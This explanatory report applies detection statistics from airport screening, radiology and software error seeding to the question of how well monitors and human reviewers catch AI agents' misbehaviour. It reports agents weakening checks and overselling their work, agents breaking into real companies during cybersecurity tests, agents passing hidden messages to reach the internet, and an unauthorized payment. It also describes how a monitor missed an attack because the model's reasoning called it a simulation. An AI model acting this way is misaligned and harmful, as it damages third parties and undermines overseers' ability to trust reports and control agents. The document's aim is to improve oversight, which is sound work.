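People might see a rare target and still press the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty volunteers each searched 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. A tool appeared in 50% of the displays in one block, 10% in another and 2% in a third. Half of the volunteers could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next display.

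Volunteers without the correction key missed 10% of the tools when tools were common and 31% when they were rare. Those with the key missed 4% and 10%. When tools were rare, they missed 27% before corrections, so they caught more than half of their own misses. Nobody had told them they were wrong, so they must have noticed the tool as they answered or shortly afterwards. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mostly causes errors of action rather than perception, and that fast searches for rare items need a way to correct mistakes, such as rewinding the conveyor belt.

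Fleck and Mitroff's explanation seems to hold for easy, fast searches but not for harder ones. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that in later studies a correction key had only a marginal effect when the task was difficult. If haste is the problem, slowing people down should also help, but Wolfe's group found that miss rates stayed fairly high when it penalized fast answers. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the delay may have been too short to break the habit, or that watching the clock may have distracted people from the search.

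Becker and colleagues got more direct evidence by tracking students' eyes as they searched 24 letters at a time for either of two targets, each present in about 10% of displays. Without planted targets, the students missed 32% of the real ones. They never looked at the target in 17.8% of the displays that contained one. These cases account for more than half of the misses, and a correction key can't help with them because the student never saw the target.

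### When a measured rate carries over

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested directly whether frequent planting inflates a detection rate. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half of the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

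The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed that real patients depended on them. Whatever the cause, an auditor who relied on the laboratory detection rate would underestimate the number of missed cancers. If the clinic found 70 cancers, the auditor would estimate about ten misses using the laboratory rate of 88%, but 30 using the 70% rate measured in the clinic.

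The same reasoning applies to airports, but how much a test inflates the detection rate depends on how the airport plants weapons. If it tests officers in a special session with many weapons, the result overstates how well they detect rare weapons on an ordinary day. If planted images appear throughout every shift, officers always work under test conditions, so the measured rate should hold for real threats that look like the planted ones. It may not hold after the airport stops planting images.

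The measured miss rate also may not hold for unfamiliar threats. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a T or an O and planted extra copies of only one of the letters. The students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Officers who see many planted guns might likewise get better at finding guns but stay just as likely to miss a new kind of bomb. Their measured hit rate would still rise, because the airport calculates it from the library of images they have learned to recognize. The same problem arises with planted bugs and planted agent transcripts.

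Covert tests avoid most of this inflation because they are too infrequent to change what officers expect, but warnings can distort their results. Once an officer catches one tester, word can spread that a test is under way, and later attempts at that airport no longer measure ordinary vigilance. A warning would normally raise the detection rate, so it can't explain a rate as low as 3 in 70, but it could make a good result meaningless. Evans and colleagues reduced this risk by spreading the planted cases over nine months and revealing each one only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. None of the radiologists reported recognizing a planted case before then.

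A hit rate should also be reported with a false-positive rate, because an officer who flags every bag catches every planted weapon. The hospital study used the 50 healthy mammograms to measure false positives. Radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of them in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, detection was better in the laboratory partly because radiologists were more willing to call any scan suspicious there.

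## Planted bugs and planted transcripts: calibrating reviewers of software and AI logs

Error seeding is the software equivalent of the planted weapon. Harlan Mills, a mathematician at IBM, developed it in the early 1970s to estimate how many bugs remain in a program after testing.

### Estimating what reviewers missed

Suppose a team plants S bugs in a program, and testers who can't tell planted bugs from natural ones find s planted bugs and n natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the testers have found about the same share of each, so the program started with about n × S/s natural bugs. If they find 16 of 20 planted bugs and 12 natural ones, the estimate is 12 × 20/16 = 15 natural bugs, of which about three have not been found.

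Twenty planted bugs give only a rough detection rate. The 95% confidence interval for 16 found out of 20 runs from 56% to 94%, which puts the number of natural bugs between 13 and 21. If the testers had found 160 of 200 planted bugs, the range would be 14 to 16. Planting more bugs doesn't help if they are easier to find than natural ones, which was also a worry with projected X-ray images. Testers who catch 80% of planted bugs but only 40% of natural ones will find 12 natural bugs when there are 30, twice the estimate of 15.

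Capture–recapture estimates the total number of violations without planting any. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For a log, two reviewers read it separately. If the first finds n₁ violations, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂/m. If the first reviewer finds 20, the second finds 15, and they share 10, then the second found half of the first one's violations. Her detection rate therefore seems to be about 50%, and her 15 finds suggest about 30 violations in all. Together they found 25, which leaves about five that neither found.

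This works only if a violation found by one reviewer is no more likely than the others to be found by the second. In practice, both tend to find the easy ones. If a log contains 15 obvious violations and 15 subtle ones, and both reviewers find everything obvious and nothing subtle, then n₁, n₂ and m are all 15. The estimate is 15, half the true number, and the reviewers' perfect agreement makes it look reliable. Two reviewers built on the same language model are especially likely to produce this error.

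### When nobody finds a natural violation

Neither estimate works on an empty record. With n = 0, Mills's formula gives zero whether the testers found 19 of the 20 planted bugs or only one. Capture–recapture gives 0 × 0/0, which is undefined. Ecologists' corrected version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, avoids dividing by zero but gives zero however careless the reviewers were.

Even when reviewers find no natural violations, seeding gives the evaluator a detection rate, and therefore the upper bound on hidden violations from the first section. If reviewers caught 16 of 20 planted violations and no natural ones, at most one natural violation is hidden, at 95% confidence. The bound rises to three if the true detection rate is at the low end of its interval. Capture–recapture can't provide such a bound, because two empty lists contain no information about either reviewer's detection rate.

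A team can also keep testing until it has found every planted bug. Suppose one natural bug exists and is as hard to find as the S planted ones. All S + 1 bugs are then equally likely to be found last, so the chance that the natural bug is still missing when the team finds the last planted one is 1/(S + 1). With 19 planted bugs, that is 5%. A team that finds all 19 and nothing else can therefore be 95% confident that no natural bug of similar difficulty exists. This reasoning does not apply to a kind of bug that the testers never find.

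### Synthetic transcripts at AI companies

AI companies let agents do much of their internal work, and some have a second model, the monitor, read the agents' transcripts afterwards and flag suspicious ones. People review at least some of the flags. To measure how well this works, companies use error seeding with transcripts in place of code. They write synthetic transcripts that contain the harmful actions they worry about and check whether the monitor flags them.

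The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, reviewed this kind of monitoring in its 2026 paper *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. As far as it knew at the time, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything on the subject. GovAI concluded that outsiders can't judge from the published figures how effective either company's system is.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 gives more detailed figures. It says a monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic transcripts with subtle attacks, all 37 in a set of simple attacks and 98% of 46 in another set. The monitor also caught all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include an attack. These are probably the most realistic, but five out of five is compatible with a detection rate as low as 55%. In real use, neither the monitor nor employees found any action that would contribute significantly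 to the kinds of sabotage the report considers.

These detection rates cover only the monitor, which is the first stage of review. The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model then discarded common types of false alarm, and a third step summarized the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags. Anthropic had tested the monitor but not the second model. If the second model discards a real attack because the attack looks like a common false alarm, the published rate still counts it as caught, but no person sees it. GovAI criticizes the reporting on this point.

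The monitor also can't flag what it doesn't read. In February it ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands for most employees, though each check covered the whole session up to that point. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the next edition, coverage by then varied widely by type of traffic. One monitor read all the output, but not the prompts, from common agent programs where the model reasoned at length. Another, which also read the prompts, covered 25% of consequential tool calls by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. People reviewed about 50 transcripts a week.

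At 0.2% coverage, even a perfect monitor has a detection rate of 0.2%. If it flags nothing, the traffic could still contain almost 1,500 violations. As the monitor becomes more accurate, this number depends increasingly on coverage alone.

### Why agreement with staff reports proves little

Over five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions, IT Brief UK reports. No real session triggered the top severity level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case employees had reported on their own, as well as cases nobody had reported.

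This is capture–recapture with the employees as the second reviewer. The monitor found everything the employees found, so m equals n₂ and the formula estimates the total as n₁, the number the monitor flagged. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that the monitor missed nothing.

GovAI objects that employees may notice only obvious misbehavior. Suppose agents commit 40 obvious violations and 60 subtle ones. The monitor catches all 40 obvious ones and six of the subtle ones, while employees report ten, all obvious. The estimated total is 46 × 10/10 = 46, although there were 100. The monitor agrees with every staff report even though it detects only 46% of violations. With enough reports, agreement does rule out a monitor that fails on obvious cases, so it is a useful minimum check. But it is very weak evidence that an empty top severity level means no such violations occurred, because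 a scheming agent would presumably avoid anything a colleague would notice.

### From violation to verdict

GovAI recommends that companies publish or ensure five things:

- the share of model output that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that get through the whole pipeline to a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer then escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection
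- synthetic attacks that resemble the real ones they are supposed to stand for.

Multiplying the first three gives a single detection rate. The example below follows 100 violations through a pipeline, using published rates where they exist. The rates come from different systems, so the result doesn't describe any real company.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Violations left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the transcript | 50% | 50 |
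| The monitor flags it | 91% | 45.5 |
| The second model keeps the flag | 80% (assumed) | 36.4 |
| A person recognizes the violation | 76% | 27.6 |

The first figure is roughly the share of agent text that reached Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor in August, and the second is the February detection rate for subtle attacks. The overall rate is 28%. If the pipeline confirms no violations, up to nine could be hidden, though an evaluator who knew only the 91% figure would have put the limit at one.

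The human rate comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 volunteers approved or denied actions that an agent proposed. Half of the actions violated the user's instructions. In a typical case, the agent asks to send an approved recipient a file that it has filled with data the user wanted kept private. With a conventional prompt, which describes only the next action, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 32.5% when shown the full history in chronological order, and 24.2% when shown the same facts organized around what the action would cause. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, but the overall drop from 55% is large.

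The reviewer's detection rate therefore depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. With the conventional prompt, the last stage of the example would catch 45% instead of 76%, and the overall detection rate would fall to 16%. A researcher who mostly reads summaries is in a similar position if a summary omits the decisive step. Trained staff may do better than volunteers, but the violations they look for are also far rarer, and rarity made airport screeners and radiologists miss more.

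Multiplying the stages' rates is accurate only if each rate applies to the transcripts that the previous stage passed on. Violations that a monitor has flagged are probably easier than average for people to recognize, so the true overall rate is probably higher than 28%. Sending synthetic transcripts through the entire pipeline, as GovAI's second and third recommendations require, makes this assumption unnecessary.

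Delay matters because a count covers only what reviewers have finished. If review takes a month, a report on the past two weeks will show no confirmed violations, whatever the agents did. To make tests more realistic, a company can also use real misbehavior as test material, as Anthropic did when a wide scan of stored transcripts found four known incidents again.

### Correcting the share of flagged transcripts

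Most monitors flag some transcripts, but the share they flag usually differs from the share that contain violations. Missed violations make it too low, and false alarms make it too high. In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening tests. It uses the test's sensitivity (its detection rate) and specificity (1 minus its false-positive rate).

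The flagged transcripts consist of real violations that the monitor caught and innocent transcripts that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 5.5% of transcripts, the true share with violations is 0.045/0.89, or about 5.1%, a small correction because sensitivity and specificity are both high.

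The corrected estimate is much less stable with a weak reviewer. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, tested several monitors on 72 agent runs, 38 with violations and 34 without. One monitor, a language-model judge that saw each step without the steps before it, detected 52.6% of the violating runs and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe ones. The divisor is 0.526 + 0.618 − 1 = 0.144. If this judge flags 40% of a new set of runs, the estimated true share is 12.5%. If it flags 45%, the estimate is 47%. An error of 5 points in the flagged share therefore moves the estimate by about 35 points, and a sample of 400 runs has a margin of error of nearly 5 points from chance alone.

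The judge's rates are also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 37% to 68% for detection and from 24% to 55% for false positives. They overlap, so the judge might flag safe runs as often as violating ones. The divisor would then be zero, and the judge's flags would give no information about violations.

If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives −265%. An impossible result like this suggests that the judge was switched off or that its measured rates don't apply to these runs.

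Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor tracks which data an agent has accessed, which tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It detected 94.7% of violating runs with 11.8% false positives. The divisor is 0.829, so a 5-point error moves the estimate by only 6 points. But the comparison with the judge favors this monitor, because the researchers labeled the runs with much the same rules the monitor applies. Those rules can't establish whether private data was properly removed from an email before the agent sent it, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

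To correct a judge, an evaluator needs transcripts with known labels, and public collections have started to appear. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, (2025) published *MALT*, which contains 10,919 agent transcripts with labels for behaviors such as exploiting a flaw in a task or deliberately underperforming. METR released it because there were few ways to measure monitors' accuracy without such data. Some of the misbehavior arose unprompted and some was prompted, so a detection rate measured on the prompted transcripts may not hold for the others.

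Measuring a monitor's false-positive rate requires a separate set of benign actions. *SWE-BENIGN* offers 4,000, drawn at random from real coding sessions. If a monitor flags none of them, the rule of three puts its false-positive rate below 0.075%, which still allows up to 750 false alarms per million benign actions.

When violations are rare, the false-positive rate affects the estimate more than any other term in the formula. If a monitor with 90% sensitivity flags 1.2% of transcripts, the true share of violations is about 0.2% at a false-positive rate of 1% and about 0.8% at a rate of 0.5%. A half-point difference in the false-positive rate therefore changes the estimate by a factor of more than three.

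### An estimate from real coding sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies a language-model judge to about 8,600 real coding sessions and gives enough detail to try some of these corrections. Most of the sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers, and the rest came from staff at Transluce, a research lab. The judge looked for overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and what Transluce calls monitor evasion, where an agent weakens a check on the work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

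| | Sessions judged | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, *SWE-chat* | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Monitor evasion, Transluce staff | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, *SWE-chat* | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Overselling, Transluce staff | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce summarizes this as severe cases in around 2% of sessions for each behavior, but that figure is accurate only for *SWE-chat*. Across both sources, the rate is about 1.1%.

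Most of the validation aimed to prevent false alarms. The researchers ran the judge on 100 random sessions, read cases it had marked severe, compared its verdicts with their own hand labels on a small set, and revised the instructions. A second model from another company then argued the agent's side in every severe case and could overturn the verdict. Nobody challenged the judge's verdicts this way in sessions it had cleared, and Transluce gives no detection rate. The researchers also instructed the judge to treat anything unknown as not severe. Lies by omission were hard to catch because the judge had to check the whole session to establish that something was missing.

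When violations are rare, a monitor's false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share of sessions it flags, because the flags include all of its false alarms. The judge marked at most one of the 3,671 staff sessions as severe monitor evasion, so its false-positive rate there is probably not much above 0.1%. If that rate also holds for *SWE-chat*, nearly all of the 1.9% flagged there is real. The corrected share is then 2.0% if the judge catches 90% of severe cases and 3.6% if it catches half. The false-positive rate could be higher on *SWE-chat*, though, because its sessions may contain more situations that look like evasion.

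The near-zero rate for Transluce's own staff also has several possible explanations. Their agents may have behaved better, perhaps because of the instructions or the type of work. They may also have had fewer opportunities, since an agent can't weaken a check in a session that has none. Transluce makes this point about opportunities for the data as a whole. One *SWE-chat* user accounts for 41 severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half of the total, possibly because that user had written detailed review rules that agents could break. Without those cases, the *SWE-chat* rate would be roughly 1.1%. A rate per session with a review rule would allow a fairer comparison, but Transluce doesn't report one.

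### Violations that one log cannot reveal

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that even a good reviewer cannot recognize some violations by reading the log, which the methods so far assume is possible. Suppose an assistant serves many customers, and one asks for the delivery address on her account. The assistant replies with a plausible address. If it belongs to another customer, the reply is a leak, but the transcript looks the same as it would if the address were hers.

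Xu turns this into a bound. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a reviewer who guesses scores 50%. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of logs from clean runs and P₁ that of logs from violating runs. The total variation distance between them, TV, is 0 if the two kinds of log look the same and 1 if no log could come from both. For any reviewer who reads a single log,

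balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV(P₀, P₁)

The proof uses A, the set of logs a reviewer approves. Her specificity is the probability of A under P₀, and her sensitivity is 1 minus its probability under P₁. Balanced accuracy is therefore ½ + ½ × [P₀(A) − P₁(A)], and TV is by definition the largest possible value of the difference in brackets.

The bound also limits the Rogan–Gladen correction. Its divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it cannot exceed TV. When TV = 0, the divisor is zero for every reviewer, and calibration cannot turn the flags into an estimate.

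To test language models against the bound, Xu built 40 cases in which an assistant states a personal detail. Each detail had four interchangeable values, and a coin toss decided which of two belonged to the customer, which guarantees that TV is 0. Nine models all scored about 50%, the best possible result. When Xu let the models answer that a case could not be verified, which was always the right answer, they did so only 12.6% of the time. One small model approved 98% of the leaks, so a log of its objections would be almost empty.

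Models also did poorly where the evidence was visible. In the cases with TV = 1, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address. A 20-line program caught every one, while the models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that told them to check whether the value suited the question raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8% in these cases, but made no difference at TV = 0. The models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may do better on the visible leaks, though they can't do better on the invisible ones.

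A second source of information removes the limit. Xu's reviewers could compare the reply with the customer's stored record, or change the other customers' data and run the same request again. If the reply changes in the second run, it depended on data it should not have used.

| What the reviewer has | Balanced accuracy without a rule for comparing | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One log | 50.5% | 50.4% |
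| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's stored record | 68.2% | 100% |

In the first row, the models with the rule had to imagine the second run, and this didn't help at all.

Reruns are hard to compare because a language model rarely words a reply the same way twice. A reviewer who compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. A reviewer who flagged any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. Evaluators who rely on reruns therefore have to decide in advance where a leak might appear.

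Xu suggests that deliberate underperformance and behaving differently under observation are violations of the same type, since each consists of a difference between two runs. The experiments cover only data leaks and sycophancy (a model's verdict following the user's stated opinion), so the claim about these other behaviors rests on analogy. Real logs may also contain clues, such as written reasoning, that Xu deliberately left out of the test cases.

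Planted violations can contain accidental cues that give them away, as happened in an earlier version of Xu's test. Xu had written the true and leaked values by hand, and two leading language models judged that none of the 40 cases could be decided from one log. A simple statistical test then found that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable cases. Models could therefore beat chance by flagging large numbers, and three of Xu's findings disappeared once a coin toss assigned the values. Synthetic transcripts could contain a similar cue that raises a monitor's measured detection rate, and asking another model whether the transcripts look realistic may not reveal it.

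Planting can also hide the single-log limit. A company that plants only leaks with a visible sign, like the blood type, could measure a detection rate near 100% while missing half or more of the plausible-looking ones. To look for those later, it has to store not only the transcript but also the customer's record as it was at the time, or enough of the system's state to run the request again.

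## Anthropic and OpenAI: violations found months later in stored logs

A company can search stored logs for violations it missed at the time. When Anthropic did this in July 2026, it found that its models had broken into the computer systems of real organizations during cybersecurity tests. The company had run such tests since February 2025 and had no break-ins on record before the search.

### Three incidents, then a fourth

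In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into another machine on a closed network and retrieve hidden text, called the flag. Anthropic uses these exercises to test how well a model could carry out a cyberattack, so it switches off the safeguards that block such attacks in its released products.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a similar test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 runs and within a day had found three incidents, which involved six runs. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package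 to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. All three models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

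In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set from runs with internet access that the July search had missed. That search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs. The missed set contained a fourth break-in, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but another configuration error kept the exercise running. The model then took over an outside system and read one person's private information.

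The July search caught three of the four incidents known after the later search. The fourth doesn't seem to have been hard to recognize, but it went undetected for about seven months because nobody had looked at the stored transcript.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses or web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. In September, Anthropic reported that the wider search had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

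### Why the record had been empty

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Only seven runs contained a break-in, so these reviews could easily have missed them all, even if they detected every break-in in the sample. A random 10% sample of the transcripts would include none of the seven runs 48% of the time, and a 1% sample would include none 93% of the time.

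Victims did not reliably alert the developers either. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations from the July search, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, but Anthropic learned about the incident only from its own search. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents. How reassuring a lack of complaints is therefore depends on the victims' ability to notice an intrusion, which evidently varies a lot.

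The July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate of violations was much higher when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The two rates cover different models and different definitions of a violation, but much of the gap probably comes from how often the models had an opportunity to commit one. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, which include five of the six break-in runs, the model had trouble with its intended target and then found a way onto the internet. If only 100 of the 141,006 runs met both conditions, the break-in rate among them would be 5%.

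### What the wide scan can rule out

In a separate check of recent internal tests, Anthropic found less severe incidents, in which models had made use of several misconfigured sandboxes (isolated test environments) but had not compromised any system outside them.

The wide scan was also limited to one kind of violation. Its first stage discarded 98% of the transcripts because they showed no sign of internet access. An agent can sabotage internal code or lie to its user without leaving such a sign, so the scan provides almost no evidence about how often agents did either.

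For break-ins, the result depends on the combined detection rate of both stages. The scan found all four known incidents, which is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, and at that rate up to four more could be hidden. These figures hold only if the hidden incidents resemble the known ones. All four came from exercises built by one partner, Irregular, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it ran the scan. An unfamiliar kind of break-in could be much harder to find.

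Anthropic could test the first stage by having Claude read a random sample of the 472 million discarded transcripts. But even if Claude read 100,000 of them perfectly and found no break-ins, the rest could still contain up to about 14,000, by the rule of three. Planting transcripts of break-ins would be a better test. If the first stage forwarded all of 300 planted break-ins to the next stage, the same rule would put its miss rate below 1% for similar break-ins.

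In the second stage, a reviewer that wrongly flags one transcript in a thousand would produce about 9,200 false alarms from 9.2 million transcripts. This creates pressure to make the reviewer stricter about what it reports, which causes it to miss more violations.

In August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's initial scan was incomplete, and METR's may be too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn mostly from public reports, warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

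METR's investigation of the four Anthropic incidents was due to run for eight weeks from September, with an option to extend. Anthropic found the fourth break-in while preparing for the investigation. Under the terms, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information. Two other METR publications on Anthropic from that autumn deal with different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the speed of research.

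### Monitors replayed on the incidents

A company can use real incidents to check whether its existing monitors would have caught them. Anthropic ran the three July incidents back through several monitors. These included the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions before a coding agent can carry them out, and the offline monitor that reads transcripts of internal agents afterwards.

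| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Would the offline monitor have flagged the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not. It flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes. It flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

The offline monitor missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. It treated the attack as permitted because Mythos 5's written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. A long run might still produce a few flags at 1%, but these wouldn't distinguish it from ordinary runs if those produce as many.

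Removing the reasoning doesn't work in every case, because the monitor caught the research model only through what that model wrote in its reasoning. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review any transcript that either version flags. That would have caught all three incidents, but reviewers would have to check the false alarms from both versions.

The same weakness showed up in an investigation of OpenAI's agents. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyze about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and that it made errors they didn't catch for some time. Synthetic transcripts would reveal the tendency to adopt the agent's point of view only if they included a convincing excuse for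 the attacking agent.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for attacks, did best in the replay, flagging more than 40% of the turns in every incident transcript. They also flagged the instructions before the model had done anything, because the instructions describe an offensive exercise. In a capture-the-flag test they would flag honest runs too, so an evaluator couldn't use them to identify the runs that went wrong. Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests for that reason.

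Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this behavior, but it built them after the incidents. OpenAI likewise used the findings of its investigation to make its monitors better at detecting similar behavior. Replays of this kind show that a company has dealt with a known failure, but they provide little evidence about the next one. The offline monitor caught two of three incidents, a sample so small that it is compatible with any detection rate from 9% to 99%.

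Even when a monitor flags a real problem, a reviewer may dismiss it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes mistaken correct flags on faulty training environments for false positives, which kept those environments in use longer.

### Tests that gave no warning

Anthropic tests its models for misbehavior before release, but it admits that this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. The models therefore had no opportunity to do in the tests what they later did in the incidents.

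Anthropic has since built such an exercise, with a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The AI system that runs the exercise actively tries to provoke misbehavior, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary use. The models took such actions only after correctly describing at least part of the situation as fake. Evaluation awareness seems to have made them behave worse here, a possibility that Li and colleagues had raised.

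The earlier tests were also too insensitive for Anthropic to choose between two versions of Mythos 5 based on their results. Anthropic had trained only one version on tasks that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found this version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

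One of the new simulations, which recreates parts of the attack on Hugging Face, produced a more informative zero. None of the eight production models that Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. This is the kind of positive control that Kaur recommends. It rules out the explanation that the eight models scored zero because no model would ever attack in this simulation.

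### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, and classified the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behavior. It retracted this reading in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

The retraction is based largely on resampling. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, edited the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If Mythos 5 had found the attack acceptable because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have had more effect. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw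 the same outputs without the earlier context were also much more likely to judge them real.

Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. In reruns, it acted against the target 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a long-established business barely changed this rate (67%), but a banner forbidding access cut it to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behavior apparently depended on whether it had permission, more than on evidence that the company was real. An evaluator with only the original transcripts could not have told the two cases apart so clearly, because both models had carried on.

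The July account also described the internal research model's behavior as somewhat reassuring, because the model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off only about 5.5% of the time, so the one recorded case of restraint had been mostly luck.

### OpenAI's late discoveries

OpenAI could have discovered its own agents' misbehavior much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server for software packages. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the server to exchange messages and found a way to reach the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May.

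In early July the agents' traffic crashed the server, and a security team investigated. The team's leaders didn't know about the message board, and rebuilding the server erased the messages. By July 8 agents had created a new board, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face. A security alert on July 19, 68 days after the first note, led OpenAI to uncover the activity.

OpenAI already had monitors that read the written reasoning of many of its agents, but they did not run on these tests. In a replay, its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

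After the incident, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misaligned behavior. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases there by October 16. They dated from January to October 6, but most were from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed those months later. The four cases it added that week all took place in June, and it learned about three of them only in August or September. In one of the three, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used it to make an unauthorized payment.

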